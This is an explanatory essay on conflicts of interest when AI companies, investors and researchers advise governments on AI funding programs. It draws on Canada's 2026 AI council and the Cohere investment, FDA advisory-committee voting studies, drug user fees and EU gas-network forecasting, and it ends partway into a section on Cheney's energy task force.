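# Conflicts of interest when AI firms advise on the public programs that fund them

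## How AI firms come to advise on money they may receive

Some governments appoint AI strategy councils, made up of outsiders, to advise them on AI policy and spending. Members tend to be company founders, investors and academics, with some former officials and people from civil society. Many know the industry because they earn their living in it, and governments now put large sums into it. An adviser may therefore have a conflict of interest, because the adviser, or an organisation the adviser depends on, would gain or lose money from the advice. Drug regulators, energy ministries and research funders have dealt with the same problem for decades.

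### What a council does and why company people sit on it

One of the newest councils is Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mark Carney announced on October 2, 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its 13 members will advise on how the national AI strategy should develop, including on AI adoption, "national champions" (home-grown firms that the state backs), domestic computing infrastructure and safety. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, supports the council. Ministers and departments stay accountable for what the government does.

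In form, then, the council only advises. But Carney will help to set its agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026), and advice on an agenda that the prime minister chose has a good chance of reaching him. It is at least the fourth AI council that his party's government has appointed. One that has finished its work, the AI Strategy Task Force, had 28 members and a month to make proposals. In ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the government acknowledged the task force's insights alongside more than 11,000 public submissions. (ISED is the federal industry department.)

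BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026) lists among the new council's members Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures; Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare; and Ajay Agrawal, co-founder of an investment firm with an AI fund. The council also includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its safety, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. American bodies have leaned further towards industry. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* reports that all 13 of the first appointees to the US president's science council of 2026 have a financial interest in AI growth, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired an earlier national commission on AI.

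Governments want advisers from AI firms mainly for what they know. An official who plans to buy computing capacity has to know what a cluster of chips costs, how long a grid connection takes and how soon the hardware will be out of date. Companies know these things but publish few of them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the related point that regulators turn to industry experts partly because they lack the authority, expertise and resources to oversee emerging technologies fully.

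Governments also want partnerships and investment from the firms. Carney's office expects the Canadian council to help generate partnerships, and an executive who helped shape a plan may be more willing to put company money into it. When a government appoints advisers partly because it wants them as partners, it can hardly require that they have nothing to gain.

Dickinson, who argues for fewer laws aimed at particular technologies, also warns that when a policy brings large benefits to a few firms and spreads its cost thinly over everybody else, the firms have far more reason to work on its details, and the policy comes to favor them. Economists call this capture. He is writing about rules, but the mechanism applies at least as well to spending. Suppose a program costs $2,000m and 40 million taxpayers share the bill equally, so that each pays $50. A firm that wins a tenth of the program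 receives $200m, which gives it far more reason than any taxpayer to attend every meeting about the program.

### How public money reaches AI firms

In a contract, the government buys something for its own use. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the US Defense Department had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI tools for national security work. The details are hard to get, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, relied on records that his outlet, The Intercept, sued to obtain. In a much smaller British case, the government gave a contract to an institute whose founder had advised it. Officials announced in April 2025 that Mila, a Quebec research institute founded by Bengio, would get a £720,000 contract, without opening it to other bidders. Kahl (2026),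 in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a critical newsletter essay, quotes the government's first reason, its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of a report on AI safety that it had commissioned.

Grants support work that the government wants done but does not buy for itself. The nearest thing to a grant fund in Canada's 2026 strategy is the C$500m Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The trade site New Space Economy lists it along with C$700m for computing, which the government will provide through a Compute Access Fund. The official beneficiaries of the computing money are the universities and start-ups that get cheap computing time, but much of the cash ends up with data center owners and chipmakers.

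Tax relief can be larger than either. Virginia does not charge sales tax on the equipment and software that qualifying data centers buy. The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that this exemption cost the state $1.9 billion in the 2025 budget year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the value of those purchases at $33.2 billion. When legislators renewed the exemption in 2016, its forecast cost for 2021 was $56.6 million. The state legislature's auditors found that five companies had received 82% of the tax relief.

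A government can also lend money or buy shares. Canada's strategy includes C$500m of financing through the Business Development Bank of Canada, a state lender. In October 2026, Carney announced a larger sum, an investment of up to C$1.6bn in Cohere, a Toronto firm that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the money will come in stages, and Cohere has promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7bn of additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, reported that the state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose its terms. Opposition MPs wanted to see them, and asked how large a stake the public would own and what guarantees backed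 Cohere's promises.

Help with land and power is the hardest to value, because it often takes the form of a public site, a lower bill or an earlier place in the queue for a grid connection. Several US states, though not Virginia, exempt the electricity that data centers use from sales tax, according to Holland & Knight. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour and sales tax of 6%, the exemption would save that site about $3.7m a year, and a site ten times the size about $37m.

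### Program design, award and two kinds of interest

Program design means deciding what a public program pays for and on what conditions, before anyone receives money. The award is the later decision about which firm or laboratory gets the contract, grant or other support. Councils generally work on design, but their members may still affect who gets the money. If the designers of a computing program require every bidder to run a data center above a certain size, they may have cut the field to two firms without naming either. A tax exemption like Virginia's involves hardly any award decision, since any operator that meets the conditions can claim it, so the people who write the conditions largely determine who benefits.

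The Cohere investment went through both stages. Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, was a partner at Inovia Capital, an investment firm that backs Cohere, and he sat on Cohere's board until September 2026. He advised on design as a member of the 2025 task force, and in his submission that November he urged the government to make Cohere a national champion. In September 2026 Carney put him in charge of Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency whose tasks include using federal purchasing power to support Canadian technology companies. The award followed on October 29, and Inovia was among the private investors in the same financing round.

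Three weeks later, Pichette told a parliamentary committee that he had known of the talks between Cohere and the government before he took the job, but had no part in Inovia's latest investment (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). He said he had cut his ties with Cohere and would leave decisions about it to the agency's chief operating officer. His Inovia holdings are to go into a blind trust, where a trustee will manage them without telling him what they are. These steps apply to future decisions, not to a recommendation he made ten months before he took the post. His office also gives him a seat on the national council, whose subjects include national champions.

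Pichette had an exclusive interest, meaning a tie to only one competitor, Cohere. Other advisers have a sector-wide interest, a stake that rises with spending on the whole industry. The Logic, a Canadian business newsroom, reported that members of the task force, made up of founders, investors and researchers, asked for new programs to fund AI start-ups at every stage of growth, bigger tax breaks for founders and for firms that adopt AI, and more public purchasing from Canadian suppliers. An investor with shares in thirty start-ups would gain from every item on that list, whichever start-up won a given contract. Such an investor can look neutral when contracts are awarded, but the conflict arises earlier, when the council discusses how big the budget should be.

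A conflict of interest raises the chance that advice is biased and gives the public a reason to doubt it, but it does not make the advice wrong or show whether it was biased. People invest in things they already believe in, so an investor's enthusiasm for AI subsidies may well have come before the investment. Pichette may have recommended Cohere because he knew the company and thought Canada needed it, and he was not alone on the task force in wanting the government to pick a few firms to champion. Rereading his memo would not show whether his stake influenced him, since an enthusiast with no stake might have written the same words.

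Researchers can compare many advisers, some with interests and some without, who faced similar questions. But nobody can check a single adviser's motive, so any safeguard has to apply to everyone in the position, before bad advice appears. It will sometimes restrict honest people, and it may deprive a council of knowledge it needs.

### An invented council

In this invented example, a government appoints a council of 12 people to advise on the design of a $2,000m AI program. The program has three lines: $1,200m for computing capacity (Line A), $600m for grants to companies (Line B), and $200m for safety testing and research (Line C). The safety share, the part of the money that goes to testing, safety research and oversight, is therefore 10%. Seven of the 12 members have financial interests.

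| Member of the invented council | Source of the interest | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's executive | The employer sells chips for new computing capacity | A |
| Cloud provider's executive | The employer would bid to supply the capacity | A |
| Academic with free computing credits | The cloud provider gives the credits | A |
| Model developer's executive | The employer would seek company grants and has money at stake in safety testing | B and C |
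| Venture investor | The fund owns shares in companies that would apply for grants | B |
| Civil-society member | A foundation that holds the developer's shares funds the member's group | B and C |
| Academic with a safety laboratory | The laboratory would apply for safety grants | C |
| Five other members | None | None |

The executives' conflicts of interest are easy to spot, but the civil-society member's is harder to see because the money passes through a foundation and a charity before it reaches anyone on the council. In a real parallel, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a UN panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed.

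The safety academic also has a real counterpart in Bengio, who sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British funding programme, and leads a research project that it funds. Kahl accepts that each of Bengio's roles may be properly governed, but objects that the public record does not identify anyone who checks how the roles fit together. People who care about safety can have money at stake in it, which gives them a reason to favour a larger line C.

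The interests in the table also differ in kind. The cloud executive and the academic with credits both have an exclusive interest in the same provider. The investor's interest is close to sector-wide if the fund owns many start-ups. The chipmaker's executive has both kinds of interest, since the company competes with other chipmakers but may supply most of the firms that bid for line A. The model developer could gain or lose from line C, since it might win money for testing research but strict tests might delay its products.

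The invented council's conflicts look fairly limited when each budget line is considered separately, because three members have an interest in each line and nine do not. More members have a stake when the council discusses how to divide the $2,000m. Moving $100m from line C to line A would add about 8% to the computing budget and cut the safety share from 10% to 5%. The three members with interests in line A would gain, and the three with interests in line C would probably lose. Of the seven members with interests, only the venture investor would have no financial stake in the change. All seven have a stake in whether the whole program should be bigger, and the other five of the 12 members have nothing to gain.

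## What drug approval shows about advisers with money at stake

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. For some drugs, it first asks a committee of outside experts to vote. Some of those experts have taken money from the company that made the drug, or from its competitors. Meeting transcripts record how members voted and which interests they declared, so researchers can compare the votes of advisers with and without a stake who heard the same evidence and answered the same question.

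### How the committees vote and how far the FDA follows them

Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, counted an average of 12 advisers at meetings on particular products between 2001 and early 2008. They worked for Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA hired to study the votes. About seven of the advisers were standing members, who serve four-year terms, and the other five were temporary members the agency added. Most members are academics or practicing doctors. Patient and consumer representatives also take part, as does a nonvoting industry representative.

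The FDA writes the questions for its advisory committees, as MedTech Dive explains. The drug's developer presents its data, FDA reviewers give their own assessment, and committee members question both sides before they vote.

The vote does not bind the agency, but the agency usually acts in line with it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and matches 298 votes to a later decision. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of those votes, or 88%. It had approved 97% of the new drugs that received a favorable vote and a third (20 of 60) of those that received an unfavorable one. Among the approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one.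 New evidence may have come in during the longer wait.

These percentages do not measure influence, because members may persuade the agency or may only predict what its staff would have done anyway. Daval and colleagues mention a third possibility, that officials put together a committee likely to give the answer they want. Officials have room to do so. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, temporary members made up half of the drug committees in those years. When their recommendations differed from the FDA's decision, they more often favored letting the drug be sold. The agency also chooses whether to hold a meeting, and it held 18 in 2021, down from 50 in 2012.

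### Do members vote for the companies that pay them?

In 2006, Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen and his colleagues published a study of the transcripts of 221 drug advisory meetings held from 2001 to 2004. They found that 28% of the advisers who attended had disclosed a conflict, while only 1% of committee members had withdrawn because of one. They then recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts at the 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The margin usually moved against the drug, but the majority did not change at any meeting.

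Ackerley and colleagues added later meetings, as well as committees on vaccines and medical devices, for a total of 172 votes. At 139 of those meetings, at least one adviser had disclosed a conflict. Excluding the conflicted voters would have changed the result at seven of the 139, or 5%. Four changes would have hurt the product and three would have helped it. The only change from a win to a loss would have been in the 9–6 vote in 2007 for giving the nasal flu vaccine FluMist to young children.

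The recount also moved the margin against the product at 91 meetings and toward it at 36. Much of that difference isn't evidence of bias, because it came from unanimous votes. Removing three members from a committee that voted 12–0 for a product cuts the margin from 12 to nine, whatever their motives were. When Ackerley and colleagues excluded the unanimous meetings, the margin fell at 38 meetings and rose at 27.

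They also simulated how the conflicted members would have voted if their interests had made no difference. If 60% of the members without conflicts at a meeting backed the product, the simulation gave each conflicted member there a 60% chance of backing it too. Based on many runs, members with ties to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) were expected to cast about 34 favorable votes in all. They cast 29, a gap that chance could explain. Members with ties to a competitor were expected to cast about 83 and cast 95, a gap that chance would not easily explain.

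Members with a stake in a competitor had therefore voted against their own financial interest more often than expected. The FDA cited the same pattern in Lurie's data as evidence that money does not bias the votes. Lurie's team suggested instead that people with ties to any drug company may think well of the industry in general. If so, the interest that matters is closer to an interest in the whole industry than in one company. Neither team could settle the question, partly because some members had ties to both the sponsor and a competitor, and both analyses counted them in both groups.

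Pham-Kanter (2014) separated them, using 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on individual questions at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Her results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a member who backs the sponsor half the time has odds of 1. Each odds ratio divides one group's odds by the odds for members with no ties. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if ties made no difference. The table also includes a rough 95% range for each ratio, calculated from the published p-values.

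| Member's tie | Odds ratio | p-value | Rough 95% range | Share backing the sponsor if members without ties split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 54% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that members with an exclusive tie lean toward the sponsor and that members with ties on both sides do not. The second finding is less certain, because the ranges for the two groups overlap heavily and members with ties on both sides may also lean a little. The advisory-board result is large but imprecise, and the true ratio could be anywhere from under 2 to about 15.

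Such an association does not show that the money changed anyone's vote. As with investors in AI, the belief may have come before the money, since companies tend to invite doctors who already like a drug to join its advisory board. Researchers can adjust statistically for what they can measure, but opinions held before the first payment are hard to measure.

But the studies may understate the effect of large interests. Ackerley and colleagues relied on interests that members reported themselves, and left out members whom the FDA had barred because their conflicts were too serious. Most of the remaining interests were small, with 83% of consulting ties worth $10,000 or less and only two investments worth more than $100,000. The cloud provider's executive on the invented council works for a company that would bid for part of a $1,200m computing budget, an interest far outside that range.

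### Company employees lose some of their seats

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said the agency would keep employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its advisory committees wherever the law allows. They may still attend and present their views, and the agency can make an exception when nobody else has the expertise.

Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 voting study, told BioSpace in *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* that she generally supported Makary's attention to the problem but expected little from this step. Industry representatives already had no vote, and a 1997 law seems to require newer committees to include a representative. Kanter considered the conflicts of the scientific members, who do vote, the harder problem, and the policy did not address them. She also said the committees could lose members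 who can explain practical limits, such as problems in manufacturing or supply.

In 2026 the FDA called a panel to consider easing its restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A few weeks before the panel met, Perrone (2026) reported on its membership in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. The dispute had little to do with company employees. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to *This Week at FDA*, published by RAPS, a society for drug and device regulation professionals. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they work or are safe. The vote alone cannot show whether members' interests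 decided it, but when a vote is that close, the choice of two or three members can change the result.

People with a stake in a drug also speak at the committees' meetings. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* describes a study of public speakers at 161 drug meetings from 2015 to 2023. Of these speakers, 82% supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict, usually because a drug company had given money to them or their organization. Public health advocates were the exception, and 72% of their testimonies did not support the drug. The researchers did not test whether the speeches changed any votes.

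In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a national search for new voting scientists and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied consumer representatives in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. Another acting commissioner has since replaced the one who announced the search, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, so the membership rules could change again.

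### Drug companies also negotiate how the FDA reviews drugs

Committees vote late in the process, when a company already has a drug to sell. Companies have a say much earlier in how the FDA spends its money and how fast it works, which is closer to program design. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug manufacturers pay fees that help cover the cost of reviewing their products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Congress wanted to shorten delays, which the FDA had blamed on a shortage of review staff, and intended the fees to add to public funding, not replace it.

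In return, the agency accepts goals for how fast it reviews drugs. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate new goals with the industry and write them into a commitment letter.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, puts the current median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). It adds that about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States, whereas 70% were approved first abroad in 1992. The Chamber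 speaks for companies that benefit, and it credits the fees with the whole change, but patients also gain when a good drug arrives sooner.

Safety work after approval grew more slowly. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, written as negotiators prepared for the 2007 renewal, explains why. The first two versions of the law did not let the FDA spend any of the fees on watching for harm once a drug was on sale. The third, in 2002, allowed a small amount for a drug's first two or three years on the market. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of new-drug review posts that the fees paid for rose from 600 to 1,320, while the staff of the office for drug safety grew from 52 to 90. Public funding for new drug review stayed roughly flat after inflation, so the agency had little other money to make up the difference.

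The National Academies committee was most troubled by the limits on how the FDA could use the fees, though it did not object to performance goals in principle. It wanted Congress to pay for the new safety work from general taxation. It also described how the renewal cycle gives companies bargaining power. If the agency kept missing its targets, the industry would push for changes in the next round, and FDA managers knew their staff depended on the fees, which supplied 42.5% of the drug center's budget by 2006. The industry's trade association worried that the public would think companies were paying for the reviews.

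Congress later loosened the limits. The 2002 renewal let the FDA use fees to review reports of side effects, but only for drugs approved after October 1 of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2007 law, passed 15 years after the fees began, brought more money for oversight after approval, the trade journalist Wechsler reported. Companies had agreed to much of that package, so an industry that takes part in the negotiations will sometimes accept safety spending.

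The deadlines may also have caused problems. In 2002 the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that FDA reviewers were getting less training and that the rate of safety withdrawals had recently risen. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues found that the FDA had approved many drugs just before the deadline (Harvard News Office, 2008). These drugs were more likely to run into safety problems later, including safety withdrawals and label changes, than drugs that had received more time.

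The FDA rejected the finding, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. One reason to doubt the finding is that reviewers can settle easy cases early, so the drugs left at the deadline may be those with uncertain safety, which would have more problems on any timetable. But that explanation is less convincing because the drugs that ran past the deadline were presumably hard cases too. Carpenter's team could not assign drugs to dates at random, so their result is also an association.

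The latest renewal would cover 2028 to 2032. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 negotiating sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, including 12 on finance and six on safety after approval. In the same weeks the agency held three meetings with patient and consumer groups. FDA minutes show the agency and industry settling the draft letter line by line, each proposing revisions for the other to accept. The agenda in FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) lists industry trade groups presenting the proposals alongside FDA officials.

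According to the FDA (2026), some participants in the April 2026 consultation feared that the emphasis on speed would overshadow safety. They objected that the draft contained no measure of whether the fees lead to better health. They also criticized a plan for the agency and companies to hold technical meetings on Sentinel, the FDA's system for tracking the safety of drugs on the market, because the meetings would not include independent researchers. At a later meeting, after the negotiations had closed, some groups asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law itself, and officials said they would consider it.

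The draft letter would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its own discretion (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). This could relieve some of the pressure Carpenter described. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, and the current law expires on September 30 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). A senior FDA official expects the renewal to go through despite the result of the midterm elections (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

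### What a council designer can use

The voting studies give a council designer good reason to look first for exclusive ties, including ones that seem mild. Pham-Kanter found her strongest association among outside experts who sat on one company's advisory board. On the invented council, the academic with free computing credits is in a similar position, tied to the cloud provider without working for it, and may feel independent of it. If the council discusses a rule that would suit this provider, such as a minimum size for data centers, the academic's opinion deserves as much caution as the executive's.

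Her result for members with ties on both sides is much harder to apply to AI councils. When a drug committee votes, a tie to the sponsor and a tie to its competitor may create opposing interests, but an AI council often discusses questions on which every company has the same interest. The venture investor's ties to competing start-ups do not cancel out when the council discusses the size of the grant budget. Lurie's suggestion that any industry tie may go with a favorable view of the industry is more relevant to that investor, though there is little evidence for it.

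Recounts that left out conflicted advisers rarely changed the result, but this should not reassure someone designing a council with a larger share of conflicted members. Conflicted advisers made up about 21% of attendances in Ackerley's data, while seven of the 12 members of the invented council have financial interests. Suppose all seven vote to raise the budget from $2,000m to $2,500m and the other five vote against. The increase passes 7–5, but it fails 0–5 if the interested members' votes are excluded.

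A drug committee also works under conditions that an AI council usually lacks. It answers a narrow question, FDA scientists have already checked the company's data, and each member's vote goes on record. Advice on a whole program tends to come as an agreed report that doesn't show what each member wanted, so researchers could not repeat these studies on most councils even if there were enough councils to study.

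For program design, the user-fee law is the better guide, and it shows that the conditions on the money matter as well as the amount. Suppose the invented council leaves line C at $200m but advises spending it only on tests before a model's release. The safety share would still be 10%, but the program would have no money to look for harm after release. The first two user-fee laws left the FDA in roughly that position.

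## What energy policy shows about industries that forecast their own need

When the European Union helps pay for a gas pipeline, somebody has to estimate how much gas people will use. For years that task fell mainly to the companies that run the pipelines. Drug companies, by comparison, negotiate over how the FDA spends their fees, but the agency does not ask them how many new drugs the country needs.

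### How a gas project got EU money

In 2009 the EU ordered gas network operators to join a new body, the European Network of Transmission System Operators for Gas (ENTSOG). By 2020 it had 44 members, including Snam in Italy and Fluxys in Belgium. ENTSOG has duties under EU law. *Pipe Down* (2020), an investigation by Global Witness, which campaigns against fossil fuels, reports that ENTSOG is also listed as a trade association in the EU's register of lobbyists.

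A 2013 law, the Trans-European Networks for Energy (TEN-E) regulation, tied ENTSOG's work to subsidies. A gas project went through these steps:

1. Every two years ENTSOG published a ten-year plan, with scenarios for gas demand and a list of projects.
2. A company proposed its project for EU support. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not choose a project that was missing from the plan.
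3. A regional group, which included ENTSOG members as well as governments and regulators, assessed the proposals.
4. For the assessment it used a cost-benefit method that ENTSOG had drafted. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reviewed the method and the Commission approved it.
5. The Commission merged the regional lists into one EU list of "projects of common interest". Projects on the list got faster permits and could apply for EU grants and cheap public loans.

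ENTSOG's members therefore had a part in every step before the final decisions about the list. In its defense, the association's spokesperson said it had no role in those decisions, according to The Independent's *Gas companies spend €104m lobbying to ensure Europe remains 'locked in'*. ENTSOG told Global Witness that it saw no conflict of interest, that it was in a "unique position" to forecast demand, and that it did not produce the forecasts to help assess new projects. Global Witness accepts that the Commission did not rely on the forecasts directly. The forecasts reached the Commission through the projects in the plan, and through ACER, which used them in its own estimates.

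### Forecasts and actual demand

ENTSOG's early forecasts of gas demand were too high. The think tank E3G calculated that the 2009 forecast overshot demand by 22% between 2010 and 2013. According to Global Witness, the 2013 plan's forecasts were 5% to 21% too high for 2013 to 2019, and the 2015 plan's were 6% to 17% too high for 2015 to 2019. But the 2017 plan's forecast for that year was 10% too low, and ENTSOG says its 2018 figures were also low.

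Jan Ingwersen, the association's general manager, told an industry conference in 2017 that the scenarios were possible futures for testing the network, "not visions nor forecasts" (ENTSOG's *Speaking Notes* (2018)). The association has also blamed events it could not foresee, including the economic crisis, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and changes in the price of gas relative to coal. These are reasonable excuses for the 2009 forecast but weaker ones for the 2015 plan, which came years after the crisis and Fukushima.

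An interest in building pipelines would push companies' forecasts up, and the first three plans fit that. But the Commission's own estimates, which came from an independent contractor, were also too high. If the contractor missed by as much as ENTSOG did, the companies' interest explains little of the error. Both may have made the same honest mistake of expecting gas demand to recover when it stayed flat.

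The two sides disagreed most about future demand. The EU used 482 billion cubic metres of gas in 2019, and estimates made for the Commission suggested the EU would have to cut this to 336 billion by 2030 to meet its climate goals. The higher of ENTSOG's 2019 scenarios put 2030 demand at 445 billion, a third more, and ENTSOG described that scenario as compatible with the Paris climate agreement.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU gas consumption fell by about 12% in 2022 and a further 7% in 2023, according to ENTSOG's *Ten-Year Network Development Plan 2024 Feedback Document* (2026), which compares the association's past scenarios with what happened. None of the earlier plans included the causes of this fall, which totaled about 18% over two years.

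The war also weakened the critics' case. In 2020 the consultancy Artelys had concluded that every new gas project on the 2019 list was unnecessary, because existing pipelines and terminals could cope until 2030 even if Russian supplies stopped. But the EU responded to the loss of Russian gas partly by investing in new import terminals. Cross-border pipelines, which the scheme existed to support, also helped it manage.

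### Where the money went

Between 2013 and 2020, gas projects on the EU lists received about €4.7bn in grants and loans. Global Witness traced how much of this went to projects involving ENTSOG members.

| Source of money | All listed gas projects (€m) | Projects with ENTSOG members (€m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants from the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure fund | 1,514 | 1,137 | 75% |
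| Grants from the regional development fund | 607 | 607 | 100% |
| Loans from the European Investment Bank | 2,540 | 2,305 | 91% |
| Total (rounded) | 4,662 | 4,049 | 87% |

More than half of the €4bn that Global Witness calls a windfall of taxpayers' money was loans, which the companies have to repay. A company's gain from a loan is the interest it saves, which is much less than the amount it borrows. The €4bn also includes projects that members shared with other companies.

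The 87% also does not show that members steered the money to themselves. ENTSOG points out that its members run most of Europe's gas pipelines, so they would have received most of any gas subsidy under any forecast. The same problem affects a later finding in Global Witness' *Influence of fossil fuel companies at the heart of this mismanagement* (2021), that ENTSOG members were involved in all seven subsidized gas projects that had failed or looked likely to. If members were involved in 87% of subsidized projects, the same as their share of the money, seven projects picked at random would all involve members about 38% of the time.

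Food & Water Europe's *How the gas lobby infiltrates EU energy policy* (2020) reports that at least €913m, or 60% of what the Connecting Europe Facility had spent on gas, went to projects connected to the 12 members of ENTSOG's board. That share may simply reflect the board having drawn its members from the biggest companies.

The case for influence is stronger for the size of the gas budget than for who received the money. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that a gas import terminal on the Baltic coast had won a place on the list although existing facilities could meet falling demand. The auditors blamed poor information about need. ACER criticized ENTSOG's cost-benefit method because it might overstate the benefits of gas projects. A high forecast and a generous method both make the next pipeline look worth building. Even so, governments wanted new links to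 protect themselves against Russia, and they might have paid for many of these projects even if the forecast had been lower.

ENTSOG members might compete for a particular grant, but all of them stood to gain if the EU thought it needed more gas. Jonathan Gant, who led the Global Witness investigation, told the New Statesman (2020) that the companies were free to lobby, but objected to their doing so with official authority.

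### What changed in 2022, and what the operators kept

When the EU revised the TEN-E regulation in 2022, it ended support for new fossil gas pipelines, with a few exceptions, and opened the scheme to hydrogen networks. It also put more checks on the scenarios used to plan infrastructure. According to *European energy scenarios for infrastructure planning* (Bouacida, 2026), an analysis for the Paris think tank IDDRI, ACER now writes guidelines for the scenarios and gives an opinion on the draft. A board of independent climate scientists may comment, and the Commission approves the final version.

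ENTSOG and its counterpart for electricity, ENTSO-E, still did the drafting, and they also wrote the first draft of the cost-benefit method. The regulation required them to take advice from an independent group of experts, but the two associations proposed the group's terms of reference, invited applications and assessed the 30 they received (ENTSO-E, 2023).

In *Towards climate neutral and resilient energy networks across Europe* (2024), the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change criticized the operators' draft scenarios for how they calculated the carbon budget (the amount the EU can still emit) and for using outdated climate data. The board's advice does not bind the operators, and according to Bouacida they did not follow several of its recommendations. She also found that their two final scenarios for 2050 had 14% and 53% more hydrogen demand than one of the Commission's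 own. ENTSOG has argued that gas networks can be converted to carry hydrogen, so a high hydrogen forecast would now serve its members much as a high gas forecast did before. But nobody knows how large the hydrogen market will be in 2050, and an estimate above the Commission's is not necessarily wrong.

In December 2025, ACER gave a favorable opinion on ENTSOG's latest ten-year plan but asked it, among other things, to publish each project's ratio of benefits to costs. ENTSOG declined to publish cost data for every project because hydrogen companies were still establishing their positions and wanted to keep their costs confidential. It gave the full data to ACER and the Commission privately and promised to publish cost ranges in the next plan. ENTSOG also conceded that it had delivered its project assessments late, which left national regulators less time to check them, but it attributed much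 of the delay to late official approvals.

Friends of the Earth Europe (2017) asked the Commission to build its own system for forecasting gas demand. On December 2, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to a similar change, under which the Commission will write the planning scenario every four years with input from member states and grid operators, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU energy agreement targets grid bottlenecks and resilience upgrades* (2026). Both still have to adopt the deal formally. Several governments, including those of France and Sweden, had opposed the Commission's plan, partly because a scenario written in Brussels might overlook national limits. The Commission will also study whether to set up an independent system planner (EUbusiness' *EU agrees deal on new EU energy infrastructure rules* (2026)).

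### Cheney's energy task force

ENTSOG's role was at least written into law. In January 2001 President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a group that would write a national energy policy. Its members were cabinet secretaries and other officials, and it finished its report that May. Cheney's office refused to disclose whom the group had met.

The conservative group Judicial Watch and the environmental group Sierra Club sued for the records under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law that requires committees of outsiders who advise the executive branch to meet in public, publish their records and have a balanced membership. FACA does not cover committees made up wholly of federal officials, but the plaintiffs argued that energy lobbyists had participated so fully in the work that they were effectively members.

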